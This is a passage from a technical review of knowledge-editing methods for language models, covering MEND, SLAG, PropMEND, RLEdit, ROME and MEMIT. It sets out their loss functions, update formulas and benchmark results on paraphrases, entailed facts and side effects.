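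Individual examples reveal more than the averages. After one edit, a T5 model with 770 million weights correctly answered that Opel makes the Astra. It still named the correct makers of the Mustang, the Model S and the Wrangler, but it now attributed the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf to Opel as well. After another edit credited *Thriller* to Michael Jackson, the model also credited him with AC/DC's *Back in Black*. Mitchell and colleagues attribute these errors to the random inputs in L_loc, which are rarely close enough to the edited fact to train the network to leave related facts unchanged.

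They also tried a much cruder method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It caches new answers and matches inputs to them by their features, like the first memory that Zhu and colleagues considered. The cache scored 0.96 on fact-checking and over 0.99 on question answering, slightly better than MEND. Because a lookup table can score this high without changing the model, a high score on these two tests is weak evidence that an edit has changed what a model believes. On a harder version of the question-answering test, MEND scored 0.66 and the cache 0.32.

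Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that their tests had no questions about what an edited fact implies. For example, a model that has learned that Boris Johnson is prime minister should also deny that he is a private citizen.

### What a learned optimiser costs

Plain gradient descent needs no preparation. To correct one fact, it requires only the fact itself and at most a hundred or so steps. A learned optimiser makes sense only for someone who expects to make many edits.

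KnowledgeEditor's network had 54 million weights for BERT-base and 67 million for BART-base, around half as many as the models it edited. Training it on four graphics processors took about one day for fact-checking and three days for question answering, whereas fine-tuning the underlying models had taken ten minutes and three hours, respectively. Mitchell and colleagues report that MEND trains in less than a day on one processor, even for a model with more than 10 billion weights.

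After that, edits are very fast. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEND made 10,000 updates to GPT-J in 98.25 seconds, while ROME, which rewrites one layer by a formula, took more than 12 hours. These times measure only speed, and MEND's success rate had already fallen by a third with 125 edits at once.

Training the network also requires a large set of practice edits. The fact-checking dataset had 104,966 training claims, and Mitchell and colleagues used about 68,000 passages for text continuation. Every practice edit needs a plausible new answer and at least one rewording. The choice of examples also determines what the network learns to do, as the Opel problem shows.

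A learned optimiser learns which changes work for one particular set of weights, and the first edit alters those weights. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why such methods break down in sequential editing, where edits accumulate in the same model. It reports that they tend to fail after about 100 edits. Gradient descent avoids this mismatch because it computes each new gradient from the current weights, but it can still erase earlier edits.

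### Learned optimisers that keep up with a changing model

Li and colleagues' remedy, RLEdit, trains the network on long sequences of edits. Each edit stays in the model when the next one arrives, so the network is trained on weights that its own edits have changed. The loss for each step covers the new fact, unrelated inputs and several recent edits, counting older edits less, and includes a penalty for large updates. The training program adds up the losses and adjusts the network only after the whole sequence. Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the model's weights as the state, the update as the action and the negative loss as the reward.

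RLEdit reportedly still performs satisfactorily after more than 20,000 edits, at 0.17 seconds each. It is less clear how much of this is due to the learned network. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) analyses long series of edits that rely on normalised gradients and a regularised regression. Its theoretical conclusions still hold when a shallow network like the one in RLEdit transforms the gradients first, because the normalisation and the regression still govern the update.

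Later methods still use parts of MEND's design. *EMSEdit* (2025), which makes an edit in several steps, trains on the same sum of an editing loss and a locality loss. *HiEdit* (2026), a method for sequential editing, also splits each gradient into two vectors and uses one network per matrix shape.

### Training on the consequences

A learned optimiser might extend an edit to the consequences of the new fact if its training loss rewarded that. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) replaces the paraphrases in MEND's editing loss with questions whose answers follow from the new fact together with something the model already knows. After an edit about Keir Starmer becoming prime minister, for example, a training question might ask what year the prime minister was born. *PropMEND* also computes the initial gradient from the whole text of the fact, whereas MEND uses only the answer, and it edits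 lower layers.

The first test of PropMEND used RippleEdit, a set of questions about the consequences of edited facts. In about a third of the questions, the answer appears in the text of the edit, so a model can copy it. On questions about consequences where copying doesn't work, a Llama model with a billion weights scored 9.2% before any edit and 8.2% after an edit by MEND. After an edit by PropMEND it scored 22.4%, the same as the unedited model with the new fact in its prompt.

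Many of these questions concern obscure people, so a model may fail simply because it lacks the other fact it needs. Liu and colleagues therefore made a second dataset around well-known things. One invented person, Adam Jacobson, was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. One question asks the edited model for the currency of the country where he was born. The experiments used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, given extra training on 500 questions about the real entities and relations to teach it the other fact needed for each answer.

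The test questions varied in whether their entities, such as countries, and their relations, such as "currency of", had appeared in the practice edits. Each score is the percentage of answers that another language model graded as correct.

| Test questions | No edit | MEND | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 8.0 | 12.3 | 64.0 | 98.5 | 63.1 |
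| New entities | 6.8 | 9.9 | 34.7 | 42.2 | 59.4 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 58.6 |
| New entities and relations | 9.1 | 10.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 51.9 |

The training questions account for most of the gain. In a version of PropMEND that edits fewer layers, replacing them with paraphrases reduced the score on familiar entities and relations from 56.7% to 10.6%. Gradient descent on a single fact can therefore produce correct answers that the fact doesn't state, provided that a second network has been trained on similar questions.

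It is less certain that the edited model works these answers out. The dataset has only 189 real entities and 38 relations, so the network could learn to respond to "born in the United States" by adding the dollar, Washington and English all at once. That can't fully explain the results, because PropMEND also does much better than MEND on entities absent from its training data. But the larger version, with about twenty times as many weights and more than seven times as many training edits, scored almost perfectly on familiar entities and relations, while its score barely changed on questions where both were new. The unedited model answered about half of those questions correctly when the fact was in its prompt, so it already had much of the knowledge and skill they require.

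Liu and colleagues tested PropMEND on only one edit at a time and only with short answers. In preliminary trials with longer answers, it tended to make the model's writing worse.

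## Testing whether other beliefs follow an edited one (2021)

The learned optimisers of 2021 could make a new answer hold across paraphrases, but their inventors did not test whether the answers that follow from it also changed. Hase and colleagues tested this in November 2021, on the viper example and thousands of similar cases. They also compared the learned optimisers with ordinary optimisers whose settings they had tuned, a stronger baseline than earlier papers had used. The figures here are from the version published in 2023, except for details given only in the preprint.

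### Four datasets and six measures

No dataset contained all five kinds of sentence, so Hase and colleagues used four datasets. For each dataset, they trained five copies of a model from different random seeds.

| Dataset | Model | Example of a main input | Accuracy before editing | Related sentences available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (115,409 claims) | RoBERTa-base | Tardigrades are also known as space bears. | 78.3% | None |
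| LeapOfThought (14,939 pairs) | RoBERTa-base | A viper is a vertebrate. | 93.7% | Entailed statements |
| zsRE (151,631 questions) | BART-base | Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team? | 21.0% | Paraphrases |
| Wikidata5m (170,000 items) | BART-base | Mary Good has relation "award received" to | 10.2% | Paraphrases and local neutral statements |

BART-base has the lower scores because it must write out an answer, which is much harder than choosing a label.

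The viper example comes from *Leap-Of-Thought* (2020), for which Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues generated statements from two databases of general knowledge, ConceptNet and WordNet. A program combined "a whale is a mammal" with "a mammal has a belly button" to conclude that a whale has a belly button. It generated false conclusions in a similar way, such as "a salmon has a belly button." Hase and colleagues used the classification ("a whale is a mammal") as the main input and the conclusion as the entailed statement. All the main inputs are meant to be true, while half of the conclusions are false. Some of the sentences make little sense, such as "A sunlight is a good health."

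The conclusion also depends on the general rule, which is not part of the pair. If a classifier has never learned that vertebrates have brains, it can label "vipers are vertebrates" true and "vipers have brains" false without contradicting itself. Talmor and colleagues gave a larger model, RoBERTa-large, the general rules as text, but it had to supply the classifications from memory. It judged 88.8% of the conclusions correctly overall, 99.7% when it had all the necessary classifications right, and 13.0% when it had them all wrong. What should change after an edit therefore depends on the model's other beliefs, a difficulty that Hase later raised in a critique of model editing.

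Hase and colleagues scored each edit on six measures:

1. Main input: how often the edited model gives the target.
2. Paraphrases: how often it gives a paraphrase the same answer as the main input.
3. Entailed statements: how often it labels them correctly.
4. Local neutral statements: how often its answer stays the same.
5. Other data, chosen at random: how often its answer stays the same.
6. Accuracy on other data: how many percentage points it gains or loses.

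The two measures on random data can differ, because a model that replaces one wrong answer with another has changed its answer without losing accuracy. The paraphrase measure counts only agreement, so a model can score on it even when the edit has failed.

### Consistency before any edit

Before editing, BART-base gave two paraphrases of an input the same answer 69.5% of the time on zsRE and 25.8% on Wikidata5m. On zsRE, its answers to paraphrases agreed 91.8% of the time when it answered the main input correctly and 61.4% when it answered incorrectly.

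Hase and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa-base's labels were logically consistent. For the facts it labelled "True", the model labelled 85.6% of the entailed statements correctly. They then tested the contrapositive, by which a model that labels "A viper has a brain" false should also label "A viper is a vertebrate" false. RoBERTa-base's labels followed this rule only 16.5% of the time.

It seems odd that a model's answers could satisfy a rule so often and its contrapositive so rarely, since the two are logically equivalent. We can roughly reconstruct what happened in every 1,000 pairs from the published rates.

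| | Entailed statement right | Entailed statement wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact labelled "True" | 802 | 135 | 937 |
| Fact labelled "False" | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 839 | 161 | 1,000 |

The same 135 pairs break both rules. They are 14% of the 937 pairs in which the classifier accepted the fact, but 84% of the 161 pairs in which it got the entailed statement wrong. The score on the contrapositive is therefore low because the same failures are divided by a smaller number of pairs.

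The table also shows that the classifier labelled about 84% of all the entailed statements correctly, so the 85.6% it reached when it accepted the fact is less than two points higher. It labelled 6% of all facts "False", compared with 16% of those whose consequence it got wrong, so its two labels were only weakly connected. Hase and colleagues thought the classifier "too prone to predicting true" on this data, which fits its accepting 937 of the 1,000 facts.

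### The SLAG objective

To make edits spread to the right answers, Hase and colleagues kept KnowledgeEditor's network and changed how they trained it. They called their training objective SLAG, for "Sequential, Local, and Generalizing". For one edit, the loss is

L = λ₁·L_main + λ₂·L_para + λ₃·L_ent + λ₄·D_local + λ₅·D_random

The three L terms are losses of the usual kind, −log P:

- L_main is the loss on the target for the main input.
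- L_para is the average loss on the same target for its paraphrases.
- L_ent is the average loss on the correct labels of the entailed statements.

The two D terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences between the model's predictions before and after the edit, with D_local measured on local neutral statements and D_random on random ones. The constants λ weight the terms, and Hase and colleagues gave equal weight to all the terms they used.

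Unlike the earlier objectives, this loss can reward an edit for correcting another belief that follows from it. In the viper example, L_ent would reward an edit for making the model accept that a viper has a brain, while D_local would penalise the same edit for changing the answer about venom.

For sequential editing, the training program makes r edits one after another without undoing them, and adds up their losses:

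L_sequential = L(edit 1, θ₁) + L(edit 2, θ₂) + … + L(edit r, θᵣ)

θᵢ stands for the weights after i edits. When the program computes each gradient, it treats the weights left by the previous edits as fixed. This keeps memory use from growing with r, but it also means that training does not penalize the network when one of its edits makes a later edit harder.

Hase and colleagues also split each edit into up to five smaller steps. Using five steps instead of one raised success on zsRE by more than three points, and training the network with the same number of steps added about half a point.

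They then tried different combinations of terms and kept the one that did best on held-out data. For FEVER, LeapOfThought and zsRE, they kept only L_main and D_random. For Wikidata5m, they also kept L_para. The network called SLAG in their main results was therefore trained without a term for entailed statements or for local neutral ones.

### Correcting an error and swapping an answer

De Cao and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues had mostly edited question-answering models towards alternative answers from the model's beam search, a procedure that keeps several of the most probable outputs as it generates text. The model therefore already gave these targets a relatively high probability. A developer fixing a mistake needs the correct answer, which the model may give a much lower probability.

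Hase and colleagues compared the two kinds of target on zsRE with the same learned optimiser. The optimiser succeeded on 97.4% of main inputs when the target was a runner-up and on 94.5% when the target was the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong. The share of failed edits therefore more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.5%. They concluded that earlier papers had overestimated how well their methods repair a model, and from then on they tested only corrections.

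This left few cases on LeapOfThought, where all the facts are true and the classifier already accepted nearly 94% of them, so each of the five copies had only about 270 errors to correct in a test set of about 4,300 facts.

### One edit at a time

To choose a baseline, Hase and colleagues tested three ordinary optimisers, each with three learning rates and three limits on the number of steps. Plain gradient descent (SGD) worked best on three of the datasets, and AdamW, which adapts the step size to each weight, worked best on FEVER. Training a learned optimiser took between 2.3 and 16 hours, depending on the dataset.

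The next table gives the results on the other three datasets. All columns except the last are percentages. "KE" is KnowledgeEditor with its original training objective.

| Dataset | Method | Main input | Paraphrases | Entailed statements | Local neutral answers kept | Other answers kept | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeapOfThought | SGD | 100 | – | 72.5 | – | 95.5 | +1.2 |
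| LeapOfThought | KE | 99.8 | – | 74.5 | – | 93.5 | −1.3 |
| LeapOfThought | SLAG | 100 | – | 75.5 | – | 94.9 | −1.3 |
| zsRE | SGD | 99.4 | 94.4 | – | – | 74.7 | −0.4 |
| zsRE | KE | 84.7 | 89.3 | – | – | 71.6 | −2.2 |
| zsRE | SLAG | 94.3 | 94.7 | – | – | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| Wikidata5m | SGD | 98.1 | 68.8 | – | 41.5 | 58.6 | −2.0 |
| Wikidata5m | KE | 74.6 | 58.1 | – | 40.8 | 53.6 | −3.0 |
| Wikidata5m | SLAG | 87.6 | 80.7 | – | 47.9 | 63.5 | −1.7 |

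On FEVER, all three methods changed practically every main input and kept more than 98% of the other answers.

Plain gradient descent changed the main input most reliably, and it did about as well as the learned optimisers on the entailed statements. SLAG's lead of 3.0 points on those statements has a 95% margin of error of 6.3 points, according to the preprint. On tasks where the model writes out its answers, SLAG was clearly better at carrying edits over to paraphrases on Wikidata5m and at preserving other answers on both question-answering datasets.

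The classifier labelled 58.3% of these entailed statements correctly before SLAG's edits and 75.5% after. Hase and colleagues caution in the preprint that the first figure measures only accuracy, so the increase does not show a gain in consistency. The classifier had wrongly rejected all of the main inputs, and rejecting a fact implies nothing about its consequence, so a wrong answer about the consequence was not an inconsistency. Once an edit makes the classifier accept a fact, the consequence does follow, but the classifier still got about a quarter of the consequences wrong after editing, compared with 14% for facts it had accepted without editing.

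The rise does show that edits affected entailed statements more than random ones. SGD changed only 4.5% of the model's answers on random statements, but the score on entailed statements rose 14 points, so it must have changed at least 14% of those answers.

It is harder to tell whether this amounts to inference. "A viper has a brain" follows from "A viper is a vertebrate", but the two sentences also share a subject, and a gradient step tends to affect similar sentences together. Separating the two explanations would require comparing entailed statements with local neutral ones, which share the subject but whose truth does not depend on the edited belief, such as "A viper is venomous". LeapOfThought has no local neutral statements and Wikidata5m has no entailed ones, so Hase and colleagues could not make this comparison within either dataset.

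The results on Wikidata5m suggest that editing one fact about a subject can change the model's answers about unrelated facts that share that subject. No method kept even half of the local neutral answers. After an edit to the award that Mary Good received, for example, the model would probably also change its answer about where she was educated. SLAG kept 47.9% of the local neutral answers, compared with 63.5% of answers chosen at random.

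Most of the answers that changed in this way were probably already wrong, because the model answered only about one item in ten correctly. Hase and colleagues found that wrong answers were much less stable than right ones. On zsRE, edits left about 96% of correct answers unchanged but only about 75% of incorrect ones. This is why accuracy on Wikidata5m fell by only about two points even though more than a third of the random answers changed. If a model is only guessing where Mary Good studied, an edit to a related fact can easily change the guess.

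SLAG's edits also made the model's answers more consistent across paraphrases. On the corrected items, paraphrase agreement rose from 61.4% to 94.5% on zsRE and from 24.7% to 84.6% on Wikidata5m. Hase and colleagues had expected consistent answers to be easier to edit, but the correlation between consistency before the edit and ease of editing was close to zero. They concluded that a learned optimiser can create a fairly consistent belief where there was none. However, the Wikidata5m paraphrases keep the same template and only substitute another name for the person or a synonym for the relation, so they are an easy test of consistency.

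### Ten edits in a row

A developer who maintains a model will want to correct many errors over time, so Hase and colleagues repeated the tests, making ten edits to the same model before each measurement. They retrained SLAG on sequences of ten edits, but KnowledgeEditor had been trained only on single edits.

| Dataset | Method | Main input | Paraphrases | Entailed statements | Local neutral answers kept | Other answers kept | Change in accuracy (points) |
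|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | AdamW | 92.8 | – | – | – | 91.9 | +1.2 |
| FEVER | KE | 74.1 | – | – | – | 39.9 | −27.1 |
| FEVER | SLAG | 91.3 | – | – | – | 70.3 | −12.0 |
| LeapOfThought | SGD | 100 | – | 61.3 | – | 82.6 | −4.9 |
| LeapOfThought | KE | 96.1 | – | 49.3 | – | 72.5 | −15.0 |
| LeapOfThought | SLAG | 100 | – | 50.5 | – | 74.0 | −13.0 |
| zsRE | SGD | 82.7 | 90.8 | – | – | 40.5 | −2.4 |
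| zsRE | KE | 0.1 | 36.6 | – | – | 0.1 | −21.0 |
| zsRE | SLAG | 87.6 | 92.2 | – | – | 47.2 | −1.7 |
| Wikidata5m | SGD | 56.8 | 54.5 | – | 6.4 | 26.4 | −4.0 |
| Wikidata5m | KE | 0 | 40.8 | – | 0 | 0 | −10.1 |
| Wikidata5m | SLAG | 58.3 | 65.5 | – | 7.4 | 27.8 | −3.6 |

After ten edits on LeapOfThought, models edited with SGD and SLAG still produced the target for every main input. But accuracy on entailed statements fell to 61.3% with SGD, close to its level before any editing, and to about chance with SLAG.

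KnowledgeEditor ruined the question-answering models. Its edits reduced the zsRE model's accuracy from 21% to about zero. The paraphrase score was still 36.6%, because a ruined model sometimes gives the same wrong answer to two wordings of a question.

SLAG avoided this collapse, and on zsRE and Wikidata5m it was slightly ahead of SGD on nearly every measure. On the two true-or-false datasets, SGD and AdamW did much less damage. The comparison may also have favoured SLAG, because Hase and colleagues had tuned the ordinary optimisers for single edits and did not retune them for sequences of ten. Neither method was close to usable on Wikidata5m, where 7% of local neutral answers were kept.

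### Training on entailed statements did not help

Since SLAG's main results came from a network without L_ent, Hase and colleagues tested separately what each term contributed. Adding L_ent on LeapOfThought lowered the score on entailed statements from 76.4% to 71.9%. The term brought no clear benefit and may have had no effect, since the difference is within the margin of error (7.2 points) and they trained only one network for each condition.

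A shortage of examples is one likely reason the network learned to fit its training pairs fully but did no better on new ones. The entailed label follows only when an edit changes a fact from "False" to "True", and the classifier already labeled most of the facts "True". So fewer than a tenth of the roughly 9,000 training pairs were usable, and Hase and colleagues had to repeat them often.

PropMEND later showed that training on consequences can work with more suitable data. For its first test, Liu and colleagues had 3,686 practice edits with questions about their consequences. But PropMEND also did poorly on new types of consequence, so the failure of L_ent may have been an early sign of the same problem.

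The other terms had mixed effects. L_para raised success on paraphrases from 64.1% to 81.1% on Wikidata5m but had no effect on zsRE. Adding D_local to L_para raised retention of local neutral answers from 47.2% to 56.9%. On FEVER, removing D_random reduced retention of other answers from 98.3% to 40.4%, even though every edit still succeeded. An optimiser trained only to change the answer to the main input will do so even if it also changes most of the model's other answers.

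### Belief graphs

The tests so far check a few sentences that a researcher expects to be related to the edit. Hase and colleagues also looked for changes in other answers, expected or not. They used an ordinary optimiser to reverse the label of one statement, recorded every other statement whose label changed, and restored the model before editing the next. In the resulting belief graph, each statement is a node, and an arrow runs from A to B if editing A changed the answer to B.

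| | FEVER | LeapOfThought |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 10,444 | 8,642 |
| Arrows | 1.88 million | 9.71 million |
| Arrows as a share of all possible ones | 1.7% | 13.0% |
| Average number of other labels changed by an edit | 180 | 1,124 |
| Transitivity | 66.6% | 24.4% |

(The third and fourth rows follow from the first two by arithmetic.)

On LeapOfThought, the average edit changed the labels of more than 1,100 other statements. This is a higher rate than in the single-edit tests, probably because those tests only corrected errors, while building the graph meant reversing every label, including correct ones. According to the preprint, the worst 5% of edits each turned at least 2,752 correct labels, nearly a third of the dataset, into wrong ones.

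Hase and colleagues inspected several small parts of the FEVER graph and found no clear reason why arrows connected some statements and not others; the pattern looked "essentially random" to them. For example, editing the model's belief about which album the song "Hot Right Now" is from changed its answer about who wrote the film *Despicable Me 2*.

Transitivity measures whether the connections between beliefs are consistent with each other. If editing A changes B, and editing B changes C, then editing A should usually change C. It did so 24.4% of the time in a sample of 4,000 LeapOfThought statements, and 66.6% of the time on FEVER.

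A perfectly logical model need not reach 100%. Suppose it believes that Anna is in Paris and therefore in France. If an edit makes it reject only the claim that she is in Paris, it may also drop the claim that she is in France. If the edit instead makes it believe that she took a train to Lyon, it should give up the claim about Paris and keep the one about France. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a further belief, like the one about Lyon, can keep the second belief from changing with the first, but they saw no sign of such beliefs in the examples they examined.

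With arrows placed at random, transitivity would be about 13% on LeapOfThought and 2% on FEVER, so the graphs have some structure, though it may not be logical. Some statements changed after almost any edit. On LeapOfThought, 5% of statements changed after more than 5,347 different edits, well over half of the total. If C is such a statement, an arrow from A to C is likely whatever B is. A classifier that gives a statement a probability of 0.51 will change its label at the slightest disturbance, and this appears in the graph as the same kind of arrow as a confident reversal.

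Hase and colleagues suggested that statements with many outgoing arrows might be "core" beliefs, which cannot be changed without changing many others. A simpler explanation may be that the optimiser has to move the weights further to reverse a label the model is very confident in, and a larger move disturbs more answers.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) may help explain the odd connections. It compared the gradients of pairs of facts and found that the more closely two gradients pointed in the same direction, the more an edit to one fact tended to spread to the other, with a correlation of up to 0.85. It predicts that this will happen even between facts that are logically unrelated or contradictory, as the formula for a single training step would suggest. The arrows in a belief graph may therefore be predictable from the model's gradients, even where the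 sentences seem unrelated.

### From small classifiers to current models

Small models made this kind of testing practical. The LeapOfThought graph required 8,642 separate edits, each followed by a check of every other statement, or about 75 million checks. Hase and colleagues did this in 17.5 hours on a single graphics processor. The experiments are also good evidence about the tests themselves, showing, for instance, that a method can succeed on every main input while the edited model does no better than guessing on the consequences.

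However, the percentages are a poor guide to current models. RoBERTa-base and BART-base each have fewer than 140 million weights, and the classifier must output "True" or "False" in a single pass, without intermediate reasoning or the option of answering "unsure". Hase and colleagues expected that larger models might be more consistent.

Recent models do better, at least on the contrapositive. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) asked several commercial models questions in both plain and contrapositive form. GPT-5.4-mini answered both forms correctly in 72.4% of cases, and the other models did so in 92.8% to 98.6%. When GPT-5.4-mini could reason at length before answering, its score rose to 94.5%.

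These scores are not directly comparable with the 16.5% from 2021. Many questions state their premises, for example that if the ground is not wet then it is not raining, so the model only has to reason from the given text. RoBERTa-base had to make two separate judgements from memory that agreed with each other. Some questions are also only loosely contrapositives, such as whether a person who said that cats are not mammals would be wrong.

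Size does not guarantee consistency either. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested which words pretrained models accept at the end of a sentence. For example, a model that accepts "alcohol" after "When driving, it is not safe to drink" should not also accept it when "not" is removed. They turned such requirements into logical formulas and computed how strongly each model's probabilities satisfied them. They also corrected for chance, since random labels satisfy any rule of the form "if A then B" three times out of four. The models did poorly overall, and on certain formulas the larger models did systematically worse than the smaller ones.

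Neither of these papers involved editing a model. A large model that reasons well from stated premises may still fail to use a fact that an edit has added to its weights.

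## Direct rewriting of one layer and the return of fine-tuning (2022 to 2026)

The editing methods of 2020 and 2021 all based the weight change on a gradient. In 2022, a group at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion instead looked for the layer where a model stores a fact and used a formula to overwrite the fact there. This approach, called locate-then-edit, soon became dominant, and papers on it included fine-tuning mainly as a weak baseline. Later work found that the usual tests had overstated how well editing worked, and that fine-tuning had done badly largely because of how researchers ran it.

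### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. The feed-forward part of a transformer block contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a function that suppresses negative numbers, turns the block's input into a list of numbers k, the key. The second, W, multiplies the key to give another list, v = Wk, the value, which the block adds to the model's running state. ROME relies on the interpretation that the key stands for a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value carries what the model associates with it, such as Seattle.

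One matrix W can hold many such key-value pairs. If two keys are at right angles, W can map each to its own value without interference. Real keys overlap, so the values W returns are a compromise that keeps the total squared error small.

To find out which layers matter for a fact, Meng and colleagues used a procedure they called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

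1. In the clean run, record the probability of "Seattle" and every hidden state, meaning the list of numbers that the model holds for one token after one layer.
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the tokens of the subject, so that the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, add the same noise but put one recorded hidden state back in its place, and measure how much of the probability returns.

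They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries them to the end of the prompt.

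### How ROME writes a fact

Suppose the editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first computes the key for the subject, k\*. It puts 50 short random prefixes in front of "The Space Needle", reads the key at the last token of the name each time, and averages the results.

Next it needs a value that will make the model answer "Paris". ROME freezes all the weights and runs gradient descent on the value itself, a list of numbers z that it substitutes for the layer's output. It minimises

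−log P(target | z) + D(z)

The first term is the edit loss, averaged over the random beginnings. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions for the prompt "The Space Needle is a", and it discourages changes to the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. Minimizing the whole expression gives v\*. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which adapts ROME to another type of language model, describes this step in the same way. ROME still uses gradient descent to choose the layer's output, and needs the formula only to find weights that produce it.

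The formula is the exact solution to a constrained problem: make the new matrix turn k\* into v\* while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. The solution is

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)·k\*)

The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over a large sample of keys from Wikipedia text, so it records how strongly each feature occurs in ordinary use. The update has rank one, like the gradient from a single token. If another subject has the key k′, its value changes by a fraction of the change made for the edited subject:

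fraction = (C⁻¹k\*)·k′ / (C⁻¹k\*)·k\*

A plain gradient step on the same matrix would change another key's value by (k\*·k′) / (k\*·k\*) as much as the edited key's. In an invented example, keys have only two features, one shared by many buildings and one nearly unique to the Space Needle. The Needle's key is (3, 1) and another building's is (3, 0). Their dot products with the Needle's key are 10 and 9, so a gradient step would change the other building's value by 90% as much as the Needle's. ROME uses C⁻¹k\* in place of k\*, which puts most of the change on the feature that distinguishes the Needle. If C has 90 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, C⁻¹k\* is about (0.033, 1), the dot products become 1.1 and 0.1, and the fraction drops to 9%.

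This protects other subjects, but not other facts about the same subject. The model processes text from left to right, so its computation at the last token of "The Space Needle" can't depend on whether the rest of the prompt is about the city, the height or the architect. All three prompts therefore produce the same key and receive the new value. Only D directly limits the effect on the other facts, and it covers a single prompt.

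### Why fine-tuning looked like a poor method

Meng and colleagues also built a harder test set, CounterFact, with 21,919 records, each of which replaces a true answer with a false one that the model rates as improbable. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. To check for damage, the test uses neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is correct. For example, after an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should still rate Seattle as more probable than Paris for other things in Seattle.

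The table gives the percentages for single edits to GPT-J. The last column measures the variety of word sequences in the model's text, and a low score means the text is repetitive.

| Method | New answer preferred | Also for paraphrases | Old answer kept for neighbours | Variety of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 388 |
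| The same with Zhu and colleagues' bound | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 623 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 621 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 620 |

Fine-tuning without a bound applied the new answer to almost everyone, and with a bound it failed on half the paraphrases. ROME did well on both tests. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, MEND also changed the physicist Robert Millikan's field to medicine, while ROME kept the model's original wrong answer for Millikan, astronomy. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from the edited models. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than text from bounded fine-tuning, but they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

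The neighbour test is stricter than the random questions in zsRE, which Meng and colleagues found too insensitive to reveal damage. But it checks the same relation for other subjects, so it misses damage to other facts about the edited subject, which local neutral statements would test. ROME is most prone to this kind of error because of its key. The neighbour test also doesn't check statements that follow from the edit, which other researchers studied later.

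### Thousands of facts at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. When the researchers applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, it worked well for ten facts but had begun to deteriorate by 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, by largely the same group, introduces MEMIT, which extends the method to many facts and several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J).

For each fact, gradient descent finds a hidden state for the subject at layer 8 that makes the target probable. According to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), this takes at most 25 steps with a learning rate of 0.5. MEMIT then works upwards from layer 3. It changes that layer's weights so that they supply a sixth of the required change, measures what is still missing, has layer 4 supply a fifth of the remainder, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. At each layer, the update is

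ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of K₁ is the key of one new fact, and the matching column of R is the change in value that the layer should contribute. C₀ is the earlier matrix C multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect old associations.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME fits the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the squared error over new and old key-value pairs together. For a single fact, MEMIT's update moves the value by s/(1 + s) of the desired change, where s = k·(C₀⁻¹k). In the two-feature example, with the same C, s is 1.1, so the value moves 52% of the way. This compromise lets MEMIT fit thousands of overlapping keys.

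With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, the results were as follows.

| Method | New answer preferred | Also for paraphrases | Old answer kept for neighbours | Variety of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |

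ROME's three scores near 50% are what a model would get by choosing at random between the old answer and the new one. MEND preserved the answers to neighbouring prompts because it had hardly changed the model. Fine-tuning severely degraded the model's writing.

On 10,000 true facts from zsRE, however, fine-tuning got 69.6% of the edited answers right, against 21.0% for ROME and 19.4% for MEND. MEMIT got 96.7%. The researchers thought that fine-tuning had beaten ROME and MEND because it optimised all the facts at once. Fine-tuning took 29 minutes, compared with more than seven hours for MEMIT.

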